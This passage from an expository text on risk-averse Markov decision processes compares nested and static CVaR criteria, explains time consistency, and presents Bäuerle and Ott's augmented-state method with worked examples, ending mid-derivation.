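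The tie for first place in the nested column shows a gap in the claim that nested criteria are time-consistent. The policy "risky after 0, safe after 4" has the lowest possible nested value at the start, yet it prescribes the worse action after a cost of 0. This mistake does not affect the CVaR because that branch lies outside the worst half. Shapiro argued that a policy is optimal exactly when it satisfies the dynamic programming equations, but for CVaR only one direction holds. The recursion produces policies that are optimal in every state, but a policy can be optimal at the start without being optimal in later states. Both directions hold if the one-step measure falls with every improvement, as the entropic one does.

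### How cautious the nested criterion is

The static and nested columns differ because the two measures limit the alternative probabilities differently. CVaR at level $\tau$ is the highest expected cost that reweighting the outcomes can produce if no probability may grow by more than a factor of $1/(1-\tau)$, which is 2 at $\tau = 0.5$. Static CVaR applies this limit once, to the run as a whole, whereas nested CVaR applies it separately at each step, so the probability of a run of $n$ steps can grow by a factor of up to $2^n$. Under "always risky", a total cost of 12 has probability 0.1, which can rise to 0.2 under static CVaR and 0.4 under nested CVaR.

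The nested value can also be lower than the static value, so nested CVaR is not an upper bound on the tail mean. For "risky after 0, safe after 4", the nested value is 6 and the static value is 6.4. The static opponent can put weight on the 8 that may follow a first cost of 0 and none on that branch's lower-cost outcomes, while the nested opponent can only raise the 8's conditional probability from 0.2 to 0.4.

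In long problems, the repeated reweighting can make the agent extremely cautious. Suppose it faces the safe-or-risky choice 100 times without discounting. Always playing safe costs 200. Always taking the risky action costs 160 on average, and because good and bad luck largely cancel out, the static CVaR of this policy at level 0.5 is only about 185. The nested criterion does not account for the cancelling and values the same policy at $100 \cdot 3.2 = 320$. An agent using this criterion would choose the safe action however many repetitions there were.

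Without discounting, the nested value can be infinite when the expected cost is small. Suppose an agent repeats a task until it succeeds, and each attempt costs 1 and succeeds with probability 1/2. The expected total cost is 2, and its static CVaR at level 0.5 is 3. The nested equation is $V = 1 + V$, which has no finite solution, because the nested CVaR doubles the probability of failure at every attempt to 1, and the task then never ends. Çavuş and Ruszczyński studied such problems, which stop when the system reaches a final state, and found that the usual condition for a finite expected cost does not guarantee a finite nested value. They require the system to be "risk-transient", which roughly means that it reaches the final state fast enough even under the worst alternative probabilities.

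In the first version of their paper, Çavuş and Ruszczyński also show that a randomised policy can be strictly better than every deterministic one under a nested criterion. This cannot happen with nested CVaR at a fixed level in each state, because CVaR is concave in the distribution, which other coherent measures need not be.

The nested value also depends on when uncertainty resolves. Suppose a cost of 8 occurs with probability 1/4, and the cost is otherwise 0. If a single draw determines whether it occurs, the CVaR at level 0.5 is 4. If it occurs only when two successive coin tosses both come up tails, the nested CVaR is 8, even though the total cost has the same distribution. The nested value is therefore hard to explain to someone who wants to know how bad the worst half of the runs will be, and Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz concede that a risk measure on the total is somewhat easier to interpret.

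They also note that nested CVaR is very popular in applications. One good reason is that the agent needs no extra state variable, and each update takes little more computation than for expected cost. Some problems become even simpler, such as Shapiro's example of an investor who rebalances a portfolio over several periods, with returns that are independent from one period to the next. Under a nested coherent criterion, the investor can solve each period separately, and the best proportions don't depend on current wealth. The nested criterion may also be the right objective for an agent who will reassess the risk at every step, such as a fund that must satisfy its supervisor each year. It is a poor choice for an agent who cares about the tail of the total cost and uses it only because it is easy to solve.

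### Why only the entropic risk measure avoids the choice

Kupper and Schachermayer's 2009 theorem shows that, under mild regularity conditions and without requiring coherence, only the entropic risk measures are time-consistent and depend only on the distribution of the total. This family includes the expectation and the worst case as its limits for $\lambda \to 0$ and $\lambda \to \infty$.

The argument starts with a gamble that leads to one of two further gambles. Time consistency lets the agent replace each further gamble with a sure cost of equal risk. If the risk measure also depends only on the distribution of costs, this replacement must work for every mixture of distributions, however the mixture came about. A classical theorem on averages then implies that the measure has the form $u^{-1}(\mathbb{E}\,u(X))$ for some increasing function $u$. Adding a known cost $c$ must also raise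 the risk by $c$, which is true only when $u$ is linear, giving the expectation, or exponential, giving the entropic risk.

*Time consistency of dynamic risk measures* (2012) proves a matching result for coherent measures on finite scenario trees. A composition of measures that each depend only on the cost's distribution also depends only on that distribution if, and only if, the composition is the expectation or the maximum. Nested CVaR is therefore not a function of the total cost's distribution, unless the one-step levels reduce it to the expectation or the maximum.

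With discounting, even the entropic measure has separate static and nested versions. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz point out that the equations for the two versions coincide only when $\beta = 1$. The effective risk parameter falls over time under the static criterion, while the nested recursion uses the same $\lambda$ throughout. In the repeated safe-or-risky problem with $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.9$, the static agent eventually switches to the risky action. The nested agent always chooses the safe action, because at every step the risky action has an entropic risk of 2.19, against 2 for the safe one. Its policy is stationary, but it treats a gamble 50 steps away as cautiously as one it faces today, even though discounting makes the later stakes tiny.

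## Bäuerle and Ott's 2011 solution for a finite horizon

The nested criterion has a Bellman equation on the original states, but it changes what the agent minimises. Bäuerle and Ott instead kept the static CVaR of the whole return and added one number to the state. Ott had already worked out the method for finitely many states and actions in a 2010 doctoral thesis, *A Markov Decision Model for a Surveillance Application*. The thesis is about protecting airports, railway stations and similar sites, where a risk-averse decision-maker may not want to minimise expected cost. Boda and Filar had found time-consistent optimal policies for CVaR in 2006, but only under strong conditions, and Ott considered the structure of those policies unclear.

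### The model

Bäuerle and Ott allow states and actions from any Borel space, a class that includes finite sets, the real line and almost every other space used in practice. They assume that every cost lies between 0 and a constant $\bar C$. Costs that can be negative but have a lower bound also fit, because adding a constant to every cost shifts the CVaR by a known amount.

The problem is to minimise $\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(R)$ over all history-dependent policies, for a fixed level $\tau$ strictly between 0 and 1, a given starting state and $N$ steps. (Bäuerle and Ott number the steps from 0 to $N$, so their horizon $N$ has $N+1$ decisions.)

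The model has to keep the costs random. An agent who minimises expected cost can replace each random cost with its mean, as textbooks usually do from the start. Ott points out that this won't work for a risk-sensitive criterion, because the spread of a single step's cost also affects the spread of the return.

### The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula

The solution starts from a way of writing CVaR as the result of a minimisation:

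$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(X) = \min_{s \in \mathbb{R}} \Big\{ s + \frac{1}{1-\tau}\, \mathbb{E}\big[(X-s)^+\big] \Big\},$$

where $(X-s)^+$ is the excess of the cost over $s$, or 0 if the cost is below $s$. One can think of $s$ as a reserve. The agent sets aside $s$ and pays a penalty of $1/(1-\tau)$ for each unit by which the cost exceeds it. At $\tau = 0.5$ each unit of excess costs 2, and at $\tau = 0.95$ it costs 20. The CVaR is the expected bill when the agent chooses the best reserve.

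Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, proved the formula for continuous distributions, with financial portfolios in mind. Their 2002 paper, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extended it to every distribution with a finite mean, including those in which single outcomes have positive probability. MDPs with finitely many costs always produce distributions of the latter kind.

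For any $s$, every cost is at most $s$ plus its excess over $s$. The CVaR is the average cost over the worst $1-\tau$ share of outcomes, so it is at most $s$ plus the average excess within that share. That average excess is at most $\mathbb{E}[(X-s)^+]/(1-\tau)$, because the expectation also counts any excess outside the share. The bracket is therefore at least the CVaR for every $s$.

Now let $s$ be the VaR. Every outcome in the worst share is at least $s$, so each one equals $s$ plus its excess. Every outcome above $s$ belongs to the worst share, so outcomes outside it have no excess. Both inequalities therefore become equalities, and the bracket equals the CVaR.

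Rockafellar and Uryasev's own proof uses the slope of the bracket as a function of $s$. To the right of $s$ it is

$$\frac{P(X \le s) - \tau}{1-\tau}.$$

The bracket therefore falls while $P(X \le s)$ is below $\tau$ and rises once it exceeds $\tau$. The VaR is always the smallest minimiser, and there are others only if $P(X \le s)$ equals $\tau$ over an interval. This happens in the two-step example under the policy "safe after 0, risky after 4", whose total cost is 2, 4 or 12 with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The bracket is $2 + 2(0.4 \cdot 2 + 0.1 \cdot 10) = 5.6$ at $s = 2$ and $4 + 2 \cdot 0.1 \cdot 8 = 5.6$ at $s = 4$, and it is constant in between.

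The formula needs no special rule to split an outcome that straddles the edge of the worst share. Rockafellar and Uryasev note that no such formula exists for the two simpler definitions of tail risk: the expected cost given that the cost is at least the VaR, and the expected cost given that it is above the VaR.

### Swapping the minimisations

Put the formula into the problem, and the agent has two things to minimise over, the policy $\pi$ and the number $s$. The lowest value over all pairs does not depend on which of the two comes first, so

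$$\inf_\pi \mathrm{CVaR}^\pi_\tau(R) = \inf_{s} \Big\{ s + \frac{1}{1-\tau}\, \inf_\pi \mathbb{E}^\pi\big[(R-s)^+\big] \Big\}.$$

This exchange takes one line and removes the main obstacle, because the cut-off in the inner problem on the right is now a constant that doesn't depend on the policy. The inner criterion is the expectation of a fixed function of the return, as with exponential utility and the target-level criterion, so the agent can again average in two stages. The outer problem is a search over a single number.

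Rockafellar and Uryasev had used the same exchange to choose portfolios. An investor's portfolio does not affect the probabilities of market movements, so the joint problem is convex if the loss is convex in the portfolio. They warned that the convexity results rely on this independence. In an MDP, the actions do affect the probabilities, so the outer search may no longer be a convex problem. The exchange still holds because it does not require convexity.

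### The augmented decision process

The inner problem is to find the policy with the lowest expected excess over a given threshold $s$. Let $w_n(x,s)$ be this lowest value from state $x$ with $n$ steps left. The return again splits into the first cost $C$ and the rest $\beta R'$, and for $\beta > 0$ the excess can be rearranged:

$$(C + \beta R' - s)^+ = \beta \Big( R' - \frac{s - C}{\beta} \Big)^+.$$

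The right-hand side is $\beta$ times the excess of the remaining return over a new threshold, $s' = (s-C)/\beta$. After incurring the cost $C$, the agent faces the same kind of problem with one step fewer, starting from state $X'$ with threshold $s'$. If $s = 10$, $\beta = 0.9$ and the first cost is 4, then 6 units remain in today's terms. Because later costs are discounted, these cover $6/0.9 \approx 6.67$ units of cost at the next step, which is the new threshold. If the first cost is 13, the new threshold is about $-3.33$.

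Bäuerle and Ott turn this into an ordinary MDP whose state is the pair $(x,s)$ and whose admissible actions are those of the original state $x$. An action moves the pair to $(X', (s-C)/\beta)$, with the same probabilities as before. The individual steps have no cost, because the threshold update already accounts for $C$. The only cost is a terminal cost of $s_N^- = \max(-s_N, 0)$, where $s_N$ is the threshold after $N$ steps. If the initial threshold is $s$, then $s_N = (s-R)/\beta^N$, so the terminal cost discounted by $\beta^N$ is $(R-s)^+$.

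The Bellman equation for the augmented MDP is $w_{n+1} = T w_n$ with $w_0(x,s) = s^-$ and

$$Tv(x,s) = \beta \inf_{a \in D(x)} \mathbb{E}\Big[\, v\Big(X', \frac{s-C}{\beta}\Big) \,\Big|\, x, a \Big].$$

The extra number and its update are the same as in the target-level recursion. But the final penalty here grows with the amount by which the return exceeds the budget, whereas the target-level penalty depends only on whether the return exceeds it.

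### Why a longer memory gains nothing

Bäuerle and Ott's Theorem 3.2 shows that the recursion solves the inner problem. Half of the theorem covers policies that choose each action using only the time, the state and the current threshold. For such a policy, applying the one-step update with the policy's actions gives exactly the policy's expected excess $\mathbb{E}[(R-s)^+]$.

The proof is by induction. With no steps left, the return is 0 and its excess over $s$ is $s^-$. If the claim is true for $n$ steps, then with $n+1$ steps left the update averages $\beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[(R' - (s-c)/\beta)^+\big]$ over the first cost $c$ and the next state. By the rearrangement above, this is the average of $\mathbb{E}[(c + \beta R' - s)^+]$, which is the expected excess for $n+1$ steps.

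The other half is that no policy does better by remembering more. The proof places the history-dependent policies of the original problem between two other classes. They include every policy based on the time, state and threshold, because the agent can work out the current threshold from the starting one and the past costs. They are in turn included among the history-dependent policies of the augmented MDP, because an augmented history contains the original one. A larger class can only have a lower or equal minimum, so

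$$\inf_{\text{time, state, threshold}} \;\ge\; \inf_{\text{original history}} \;\ge\; \inf_{\text{augmented history}}.$$

But the augmented problem is an ordinary MDP with an expected cost, so remembering more than the current augmented state cannot lower that cost. The two ends of the chain of inequalities are therefore equal, and the middle equals both. If a minimising action exists at every stage, the policy that always takes it is optimal among all history-dependent policies.

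Bäuerle and Ott call the threshold a "sufficient statistic" of the past. Without discounting, costs of 3 and then 1 leave the same threshold as costs of 1 and then 3. If both sequences also lead to the same state, the remaining problems are identical, so a history-dependent policy gains nothing by treating the two pasts differently.

Randomising does not help either. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026), which uses the same kind of augmented state for rewards, explains that for a fixed threshold the criterion is linear in the action probabilities, so a mixture of actions is never better than the best action in it. This is true for every threshold, and the lowest CVaR is a minimum over thresholds, so it also holds for CVaR. Ott's thesis allowed randomised policies and still found a deterministic optimum.

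### When an optimal policy exists

On general spaces, the recursion may give a lowest value that no policy attains. Bäuerle and Ott rule this out with three conditions, which they call Assumption (C):

1. The set $D(x)$ of admissible actions is compact for every state $x$.
2. The sets $D(x)$ are upper semicontinuous in $x$. If states $x_n$ converge to $x$ and each action $a_n$ is admissible in $x_n$, then the sequence of actions has an accumulation point that is admissible in $x$.
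3. For every lower semicontinuous function $v \ge 0$, the expected value of $v(X', (s-C)/\beta)$ is lower semicontinuous in $(x,a)$. A lower semicontinuous function may jump down at a limit point but not up.

Small examples show what goes wrong without each condition. Suppose the agent can choose any positive number $a$ up to 1 and incurs a cost of $a$. No action is optimal, because the agent can always reduce the cost by choosing a smaller $a$. Condition 1 excludes this problem because the set of actions is not compact.

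Next, suppose the agent moves to a point $x$ between 0 and 1, inclusive, and incurs a cost of $x$. The following action costs 0 at every positive $x$, but at $x = 0$ the only action costs 1. The total cost falls as $x$ approaches 0 but is 1 at $x = 0$ itself, so again there is no best choice. Each set of actions is compact, but the zero-cost action disappears in the limit, which condition 2 forbids.

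In the final example, the agent chooses $a$ from the interval $[0, 1]$ and incurs a cost of $a$, except that $a = 0$ costs 1. The action set is compact and always the same, but the cost jumps up at $a = 0$, which violates condition 3. All three conditions always hold in models with finitely many states and actions.

Under Assumption (C), Theorem 3.4 gives an optimal policy for the inner problem that depends only on the time, the state and the threshold. The function to be minimised at each step is lower semicontinuous, so it attains its minimum on a compact set. Expected-cost problems need the same kinds of conditions, so adding the threshold does not narrow the range of problems much. The requirement that costs be bounded is a more noticeable restriction.

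The outer search still needs a best $s$. Theorem 3.5 describes how $w_N(x,s)$ depends on the threshold:

- It never rises when $s$ rises, and it changes by at most as much as $s$ does.
- For negative $s$ it equals $\tilde c(x) - s$, where $\tilde c(x)$ is the lowest expected cost from $x$.
- It is 0 once $s$ is so large that the return can never exceed it.

The terminal charge $s^-$ has these properties, and the operator $T$ preserves them. The formula for negative thresholds implies that once past costs have used up the threshold, every further unit of cost counts in full, so the agent minimises the expected remaining cost.

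Theorem 3.6 then follows. The outer objective $s + w_N(x,s)/(1-\tau)$ equals $s$ for large $s$ and $(\tilde c(x) - \tau s)/(1-\tau)$ for negative $s$, so it grows without limit in both directions. It is also continuous, so it has a minimum at some $s^*$. An agent who starts the augmented problem in $(x, s^*)$ and follows an optimal policy for it minimises the CVaR of the return over all history-dependent policies.

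The function $w_N$ does not depend on the level $\tau$, which enters only through the factor $1/(1-\tau)$ in the outer search. An agent who has solved the inner problem for every threshold can therefore find the optimal policy for any level without solving that problem again.

### The two-step example

At the second step, with a remaining threshold $s$, the safe action (a cost of 2) and the risky one (8 with probability 0.2, otherwise 0) have expected excesses of

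$$(2-s)^+ \quad\text{and}\quad 0.8\,(-s)^+ + 0.2\,(8-s)^+.$$

The two are equal at $s = 0.5$. The risky action is better below 0.5, and the safe action is better between 0.5 and 8. From $s = 8$ upward, the choice doesn't matter because neither action can exceed the threshold.

If the agent starts with $s = 2$, the threshold is still 2 after a first cost of 0. The safe action then has no excess and the risky one has an expected excess of $0.2 \cdot 6 = 1.2$, so the agent chooses the safe action. After a first cost of 4, the threshold is $-2$. The safe action then has an excess of 4 and the risky one has an expected excess of $0.8 \cdot 2 + 0.2 \cdot 10 = 3.6$, so the agent chooses the risky action. The expected excess from the start is $0.5 \cdot 0 + 0.5 \cdot 3.6 = 1.8$, and the outer objective at level 0.5 is $2 + 2 \cdot 1.8 = 5.6$. Other starting thresholds give the following values.

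| Starting threshold $s$ | Action after 0 | Action after 4 | Expected excess | $s + 2 \cdot$ excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | risky | risky | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| 2 | safe | risky | 1.8 | 5.6 |
| 4 | safe | risky | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| 5 | safe | safe | 0.5 | 6.0 |
| 6 | safe | safe | 0 | 6.0 |

The lowest value is 5.6, which occurs at every threshold from 2 to 4. The policy that achieves it is also the best in the direct comparison of all four policies, but the nested recursion did not find it. When the state includes the threshold, the agent faces two different problems at the second step.

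The CVaR of "always risky" is 6.4, not the 7.2 in the top row. For a given policy, the bracket in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula equals the CVaR only when $s$ minimizes the bracket, and is higher otherwise. For "always risky" the minimizing $s$ is 4, and with that threshold the agent would choose a better policy.

For other levels, only the factor 2 changes. The best starting threshold is 0 for $\tau$ below 0.1, 2 between 0.1 and 0.5, 4 between 0.5 and 0.6, and 6 above that. The corresponding policy is "always risky" for threshold 0, "safe after 0, risky after 4" for thresholds 2 and 4, and "always safe" for threshold 6.

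### VaR and wasteful continuations

$s^*$ can be taken to be the VaR of the optimal policy, which has the lowest CVaR but not necessarily the lowest VaR. In Bäuerle and Ott's Example 3.7, the agent chooses between a certain cost of 0.5 and an even chance of 0 or 2. At level 0.5 the outer objective is lowest at $s^* = 0.5$, where the agent accepts the certain cost, although the gamble has a VaR of 0.

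The example is a stronger objection to VaR than to the method. The certain cost has the lower expected excess for every threshold below 2, so it has the lower CVaR at every level. It also has the lower mean, 0.5 against 1.

Example 3.8 is the problem in which the agent can gamble for free or pay 0.5 to leave, with $\beta = 0.4$ and $\tau = 0.5$. Paying immediately gives a CVaR of 0.5. Gambling once and then paying gives 0.4, as does gambling twice, even though the payment is wasteful after the first gamble. Bäuerle and Ott conclude that the principle of optimality fails for what they call simple policies, which depend only on the time and the original state.

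The failure is mild because gambling twice is also optimal, and so is its continuation. An agent can therefore satisfy the principle by choosing carefully between the tied policies. The tie arises because every starting threshold from 0 to 0.4 minimises the outer objective. An agent who starts at 0 and survives the first gamble still has a threshold of 0, so paying 0.5 would create an excess and the recursion does not select it. An agent who starts at 0.2 has $0.2/0.4 = 0.5$ left at the second step, so the payment fits exactly within the threshold and does not affect the criterion.

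*Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (2021) breaks such ties by picking the continuation with the lowest expected cost among those that keep the CVaR optimal. The agent can switch to a continuation without raising the CVaR as long as it is certain to keep the total cost within the VaR of a CVaR-optimal policy. In Example 3.8, this tie-breaking rule removes the pointless payment.

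The two-step example is stronger evidence against the principle because careful tie-breaking cannot remove the conflict. Its optimal policy is unique, and after a cost of 4, that policy takes an action that would not be optimal if CVaR were applied afresh.

### Fixing the threshold instead of the level

In Remark 3.9, Bäuerle and Ott nevertheless offer a time-consistent reading of CVaR. Choosing a level $\tau$ leads to a threshold $s^*$, so the agent might, "as an approximation", express its risk aversion by choosing $s$ directly. It then minimises $\mathbb{E}[(R-s)^+]$ without the outer search over $s$. Here $(R-s)^+$ acts as a disutility function, which measures how bad each total cost is.

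After the first cost, the rest of the plan minimises $\mathbb{E}[(R'-s')^+]$ with the updated threshold $s'$. An agent who solves the problem again then, using $s'$, finds the same plan. The plan's decisions also don't depend on scenarios that can no longer happen, as Shapiro's definition of time consistency requires.

All of this is correct, but CVaR is time-inconsistent because $s^*$ depends on the whole problem, and the remark's assumption of a fixed $s$ removes that dependence. With $s$ fixed, the criterion is an expected utility, and any expected utility becomes time-consistent once the agent keeps track of its past costs.

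The effect appears in the variant where the first cost is 10 or 4 instead of 0 or 4. An agent with a fixed threshold of 2 takes the risky action after a cost of 4 in both versions, as consistency requires. In the variant, it also takes the risky action after a cost of 10, and its total cost has a CVaR of 12 at level 0.5. The lowest possible CVaR is 11.6, which the agent can reach only by starting with a threshold between 6 and 10.

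A fixed threshold also makes the agent sensitive to costs that it cannot avoid. If the agent must pay a fee of 3 at the start of the original two-step example, the CVaR of every policy rises by 3, so the best policy stays the same and $s^*$ also rises by 3. An agent who keeps $s = 2$ has a threshold of $-1$ or $-5$ at the second step. The fee has made this agent risk-neutral, so it takes the risky action in both cases, for a CVaR of 9.4 instead of 8.6.

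Bäuerle and Ott add that, under some assumptions, one can find a level $\tau^*$ for which the policy with a fixed $s$ also minimises CVaR. In the two-step example this works for every threshold. It does not work in general, as a single decision between three actions shows:

| Action | Expected excess over $s = 2$ | CVaR for $\tau \le 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Certain cost of 6 | 4 | $6$ |
| 2 or 9 with equal probability | 3.5 | $2 + 3.5/(1-\tau)$ |
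| 0 or 10 with equal probability | 4 | $5/(1-\tau)$ |

An agent with a threshold of 2 chooses the gamble between 2 and 9. But the gamble between 0 and 10 has a lower CVaR at every level below 1/4, and the certain cost has a lower CVaR at every level above 1/8. Together, these ranges cover every level, so an agent who minimises CVaR would not choose the gamble between 2 and 9 at any level.

Fixing $s$ makes most sense when the threshold has its own meaning, such as the size of a reserve fund beyond which the agent has to borrow. The agent then cares about the expected excess itself, and no level $\tau$ is needed. Uğurlu (2015), in *Controlled Markov Processes with AVaR Criteria for Unbounded Costs*, fixes $s$ for a different reason, to prove that optimal policies exist when costs have no upper bound and the horizon is infinite. In the abstract, Uğurlu describes this choice of $s$ as heuristic.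 If the guess is wrong, the resulting policy minimises the expected excess over that $s$ but not necessarily the CVaR at the agent's original level $\tau$.

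## The infinite horizon and the computation of the policy

With bounded costs and a discount factor below 1, an agent facing an infinite horizon does not have to guess the threshold in advance. Bäuerle and Ott swap the two minimisations exactly as they do for a finite horizon. The inner problem is again to find the lowest expected excess over a given $s$,

$$w_\infty(x,s) = \inf_\pi \mathbb{E}^\pi_x\big[(R-s)^+\big],$$

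where $R$ is now the discounted cost of an endless run, and the outer problem is again a search over $s$. The new difficulty is that the recursion has no last step to start from.

### Cutting off the distant future

Suppose the agent ignores every cost after the first $n$ steps. In today's terms, those costs add up to at least 0 and at most $\beta^n \bar C/(1-\beta)$, and the excess over a threshold never grows faster than the return itself. For every state and threshold, therefore,

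$$w_n \;\le\; w_\infty \;\le\; w_n + \beta^n\, \frac{\bar C}{1-\beta}.$$

This is Theorem 4.1, which Bäuerle and Ott state with $\beta^{n+1}$ because their horizon $n$ has $n+1$ decisions. The gap goes to 0, so the finite-horizon functions converge to $w_\infty$. If no cost exceeds 10, the error is below 0.01 after 88 steps for $\beta = 0.9$ and after 1,146 steps for $\beta = 0.99$.

The same bound applies to the CVaR at every level, because cutting off the future lowers each possible return by at most that amount. An agent who needs only an approximate answer can therefore solve a long finite problem. The resulting policy has a separate rule for each of the 88 or 1,146 steps. The next theorems show that one rule for all steps is enough.

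### One rule for every step

As for a finite horizon, the Bellman operator $T$ maps $v$ to $\beta$ times the lowest expected value of $v$ at the next state and threshold. The usual convergence proof assumes bounded functions, but $w_\infty$ is unbounded. At a negative threshold $s$ it equals the lowest expected cost minus $s$, which grows without limit as $s$ falls. Bäuerle and Ott therefore restrict $T$ to nonnegative functions $v(x,s)$ that share the properties of the finite-horizon functions in Theorem 3.5 and are 0 for $s \ge \bar C/(1-\beta)$.

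Two such functions never differ by more than $\bar C/(1-\beta)$, because the unbounded part $-s$ cancels. The operator also keeps functions inside the set. It preserves the last property because an agent who has a threshold of $\bar C/(1-\beta)$ and incurs the largest possible cost $\bar C$ still has a threshold of $\bar C/(1-\beta)$ after the remainder is divided by $\beta$.

On this set, $T$ is a contraction with factor $\beta$ (Theorem 4.2), for the same reason that the expected-cost operator is. The target-level recursion has no factor $\beta$ in front, because a probability of success, unlike an excess, does not scale with the costs.

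Theorem 4.3 states that $w_\infty$ is the only fixed point of $T$ in the set, and that a rule $f^*(x,s)$ that attains the minimum in every augmented state is optimal for the inner problem when the agent uses it at every step. The proof of the second part starts from $w_\infty \ge s^-$, which holds because the return is never negative. Applying the one-step update with the actions of $f^*$ to both sides $n$ times leaves the left side at $w_\infty$ and turns the right side into the expected excess of $f^*$ over $n$ steps. This excess is also at least $w_n$, and $w_n$ converges to $w_\infty$ as $n$ grows, so the excess converges to $w_\infty$ too.

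Assumption (C), the compactness and continuity conditions from the finite-horizon case, guarantees that such a rule exists (Theorem 4.4). A best starting threshold $s^*$ also exists, and an agent who starts in $(x,s^*)$ and follows $f^*$ minimises the CVaR of the return among all history-dependent policies (Theorem 4.5).

The policy is stationary on the augmented states, so the agent does not have to track time, which it must do under discounted exponential utility. In a given original state, however, its action can still change as the threshold moves. After $n$ steps the threshold is $s$ minus the discounted costs so far, all divided by $\beta^n$, and this division pushes it away from 0. If the return ends up above $s$, the threshold turns negative at some step, after which the agent minimises expected cost. If the return ends up below $s$, the threshold eventually passes $\bar C/(1-\beta)$,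 where the choice of action no longer matters. In both cases the agent can eventually switch to the risk-neutral policy, as it can under exponential utility, but here the time of the switch depends on the random costs it incurs.

The exception is a return exactly equal to $s$. In the repeated safe-or-risky problem with $\beta = 0.9$, an agent who starts with a threshold of 20 and always plays safe still has $(20-2)/0.9 = 20$ left after every step, so it never exceeds the threshold.

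Without discounting, the total cost of an endless run is usually infinite. Ott devoted a separate chapter of his thesis to the CVaR of the long-run average cost instead.

### A gambler with five games

Bäuerle and Ott test the finite-horizon method on a casino game without discounting. A gambler starts with a capital of 5 and plays five independent games, winning each with probability 0.8. Before each game she bets any whole amount up to her current capital, and she wins or loses that amount. Bäuerle and Ott turn the gains into nonnegative costs by subtracting each gain from a constant at least as large as the highest possible gain. They then compute the optimal policy for twelve values of $\tau$ and simulate each policy 100,000 times.

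At $\tau = 0.123$ the gambler should bet everything in every game. She ends with 160 if she wins all five, which happens with probability about 0.33, and with nothing otherwise. This policy also has the highest expected capital, about 52. At $\tau = 0.975$ she should never bet, so she keeps her 5. The table gives the mean final capital over the worst $1-\tau$ share of the simulated runs, so higher numbers are better.

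| Policy optimal for | $\tau = 0.123$ | $\tau = 0.492$ | $\tau = 0.661$ | $\tau = 0.975$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\tau = 0.123$ | 36.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| $\tau = 0.492$ | 17.65 | 12.31 | 6.00 | 0.00 |
| $\tau = 0.661$ | 9.91 | 9.13 | 8.19 | 0.00 |
| $\tau = 0.975$ | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

In each column the best policy is the one computed for that level, as expected. Some neighbouring policies are almost tied. For example, at $\tau = 0.377$, the policies for 0.377 and 0.492 score 14.66 and 14.65, a gap too small for the simulation to resolve. The choice of level matters a lot when the levels are further apart. The policy for 0.661 averages 8.19 over its worst third of runs, well above the starting capital, yet it leaves the gambler with nothing in at least 2.5% of runs.

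### Searching for the starting threshold

The example is tiny, and Bäuerle and Ott still call the practical computation "quite hard". The outer search looks for the lowest value of

$$h(s) = s + \frac{1}{1-\tau}\, w(x,s),$$

where $w$ is $w_N$ or $w_\infty$, and evaluating $h$ at a single $s$ means solving an MDP on the augmented states. Discounting makes that MDP much larger. If every step costs either 0 or 4, an agent who starts from a given threshold can reach 11 different thresholds in ten steps without discounting. With $\beta = 0.9$ it can reach 1,024, because every sequence of costs leads to a different one.

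The search is also awkward because $h$ need not be convex. For each fixed policy, the bracket in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula is convex in $s$, but $h$ is the minimum of these functions over all policies, and taking a minimum does not always preserve convexity.

In the two-step example at level 0.5, $h$ is 5.6 at $s = 4$ and rises to 6 at $s = 4.5$, where the best action after a first cost of 4 changes from risky to safe. It stays at 6 until $s = 6$, then rises again. At $\tau = 0.55$, $h$ instead falls from 6.17 at $s = 4.5$ to 6 at $s = 6$, so $s = 6$ is a local minimum, although the lowest value is 5.78, at $s = 4$.

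Bäuerle and Ott know that $h$ is generally not convex. They conclude that "a suitable bisection procedure" will find the minimum because $h$ is Lipschitz with constant $(2-\tau)/(1-\tau)$, meaning that moving $s$ by $\delta$ changes $h$ by at most that constant times $\delta$. An ordinary bisection is not suitable, because it repeatedly halves the interval and keeps only the half towards which the function falls. In the two-step example, the total cost lies between 0 and 12, so the first midpoint is 6. At $\tau = 0.55$, $h$ rises on both sides of 6, so the bisection stops there and returns "always safe". To be reliable, the procedure would have to keep every subinterval that the Lipschitz bound cannot rule out.

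Checking an evenly spaced grid is simpler and guarantees a level of accuracy. A threshold between 0 and the largest possible return minimizes $h$. Within this range, $w$ never rises with $s$, so $h$ rises by at most $\delta$ when $s$ rises by $\delta$. At the grid point just above the best threshold, $h$ therefore exceeds its minimum by at most one grid spacing, whatever the level. The Lipschitz constant alone would give a much weaker guarantee for a cautious agent. At $\tau = 0.95$ it is 21, so the bound on the error at a grid point half a spacing away would be 10.5 spacings.

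When the return has finitely many possible values, the agent can find $s^*$ exactly by checking only those values, since $s^*$ can be the VaR of the optimal policy, which is always one of them. The gambler's final capital is a whole number from 0 to 160, so she has to check at most 161 thresholds.

### A Bellman operator for all bounded functions

The restriction on $T$ becomes a problem when a computer has to store the function. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) shows that the zero function is the only bounded fixed point of $T$, because $T$ maps the zero function to itself and, being a contraction, cannot have a second bounded fixed point.

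This does not contradict the 2011 theorem, because $w_\infty$ is unbounded. But if value iteration starts from a table of zeros, as is usual, every update returns zeros and all actions look equally good. Better starting values do not help if the table covers a finite range of thresholds and replaces any threshold outside it with the nearest endpoint, because the table is then a bounded function and each update multiplies its largest entry by at most $\beta$.

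The other problem is that an agent learning from experience gets no feedback until the end of a run, because the augmented MDP of 2011 has only a terminal cost. In an infinite run, the agent never gets feedback.

Muni and colleagues solve both problems by subtracting the excess that has already occurred. They work with rewards, but in terms of costs their function is

$$u(x,s) = w_\infty(x,s) - s^-.$$

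If the threshold is negative, $s^-$ is the amount by which past costs have exceeded it, and $u$ is the lowest expected further excess. This further excess cannot be larger than the further cost, so $u$ lies between 0 and $\bar C/(1-\beta)$.

To find the Bellman equation for $u$, insert $w_\infty = u + s^-$ into $w_\infty = Tw_\infty$. The new threshold is $s' = (s-C)/\beta$, so $\beta (s')^- = (C-s)^+$, and the result is

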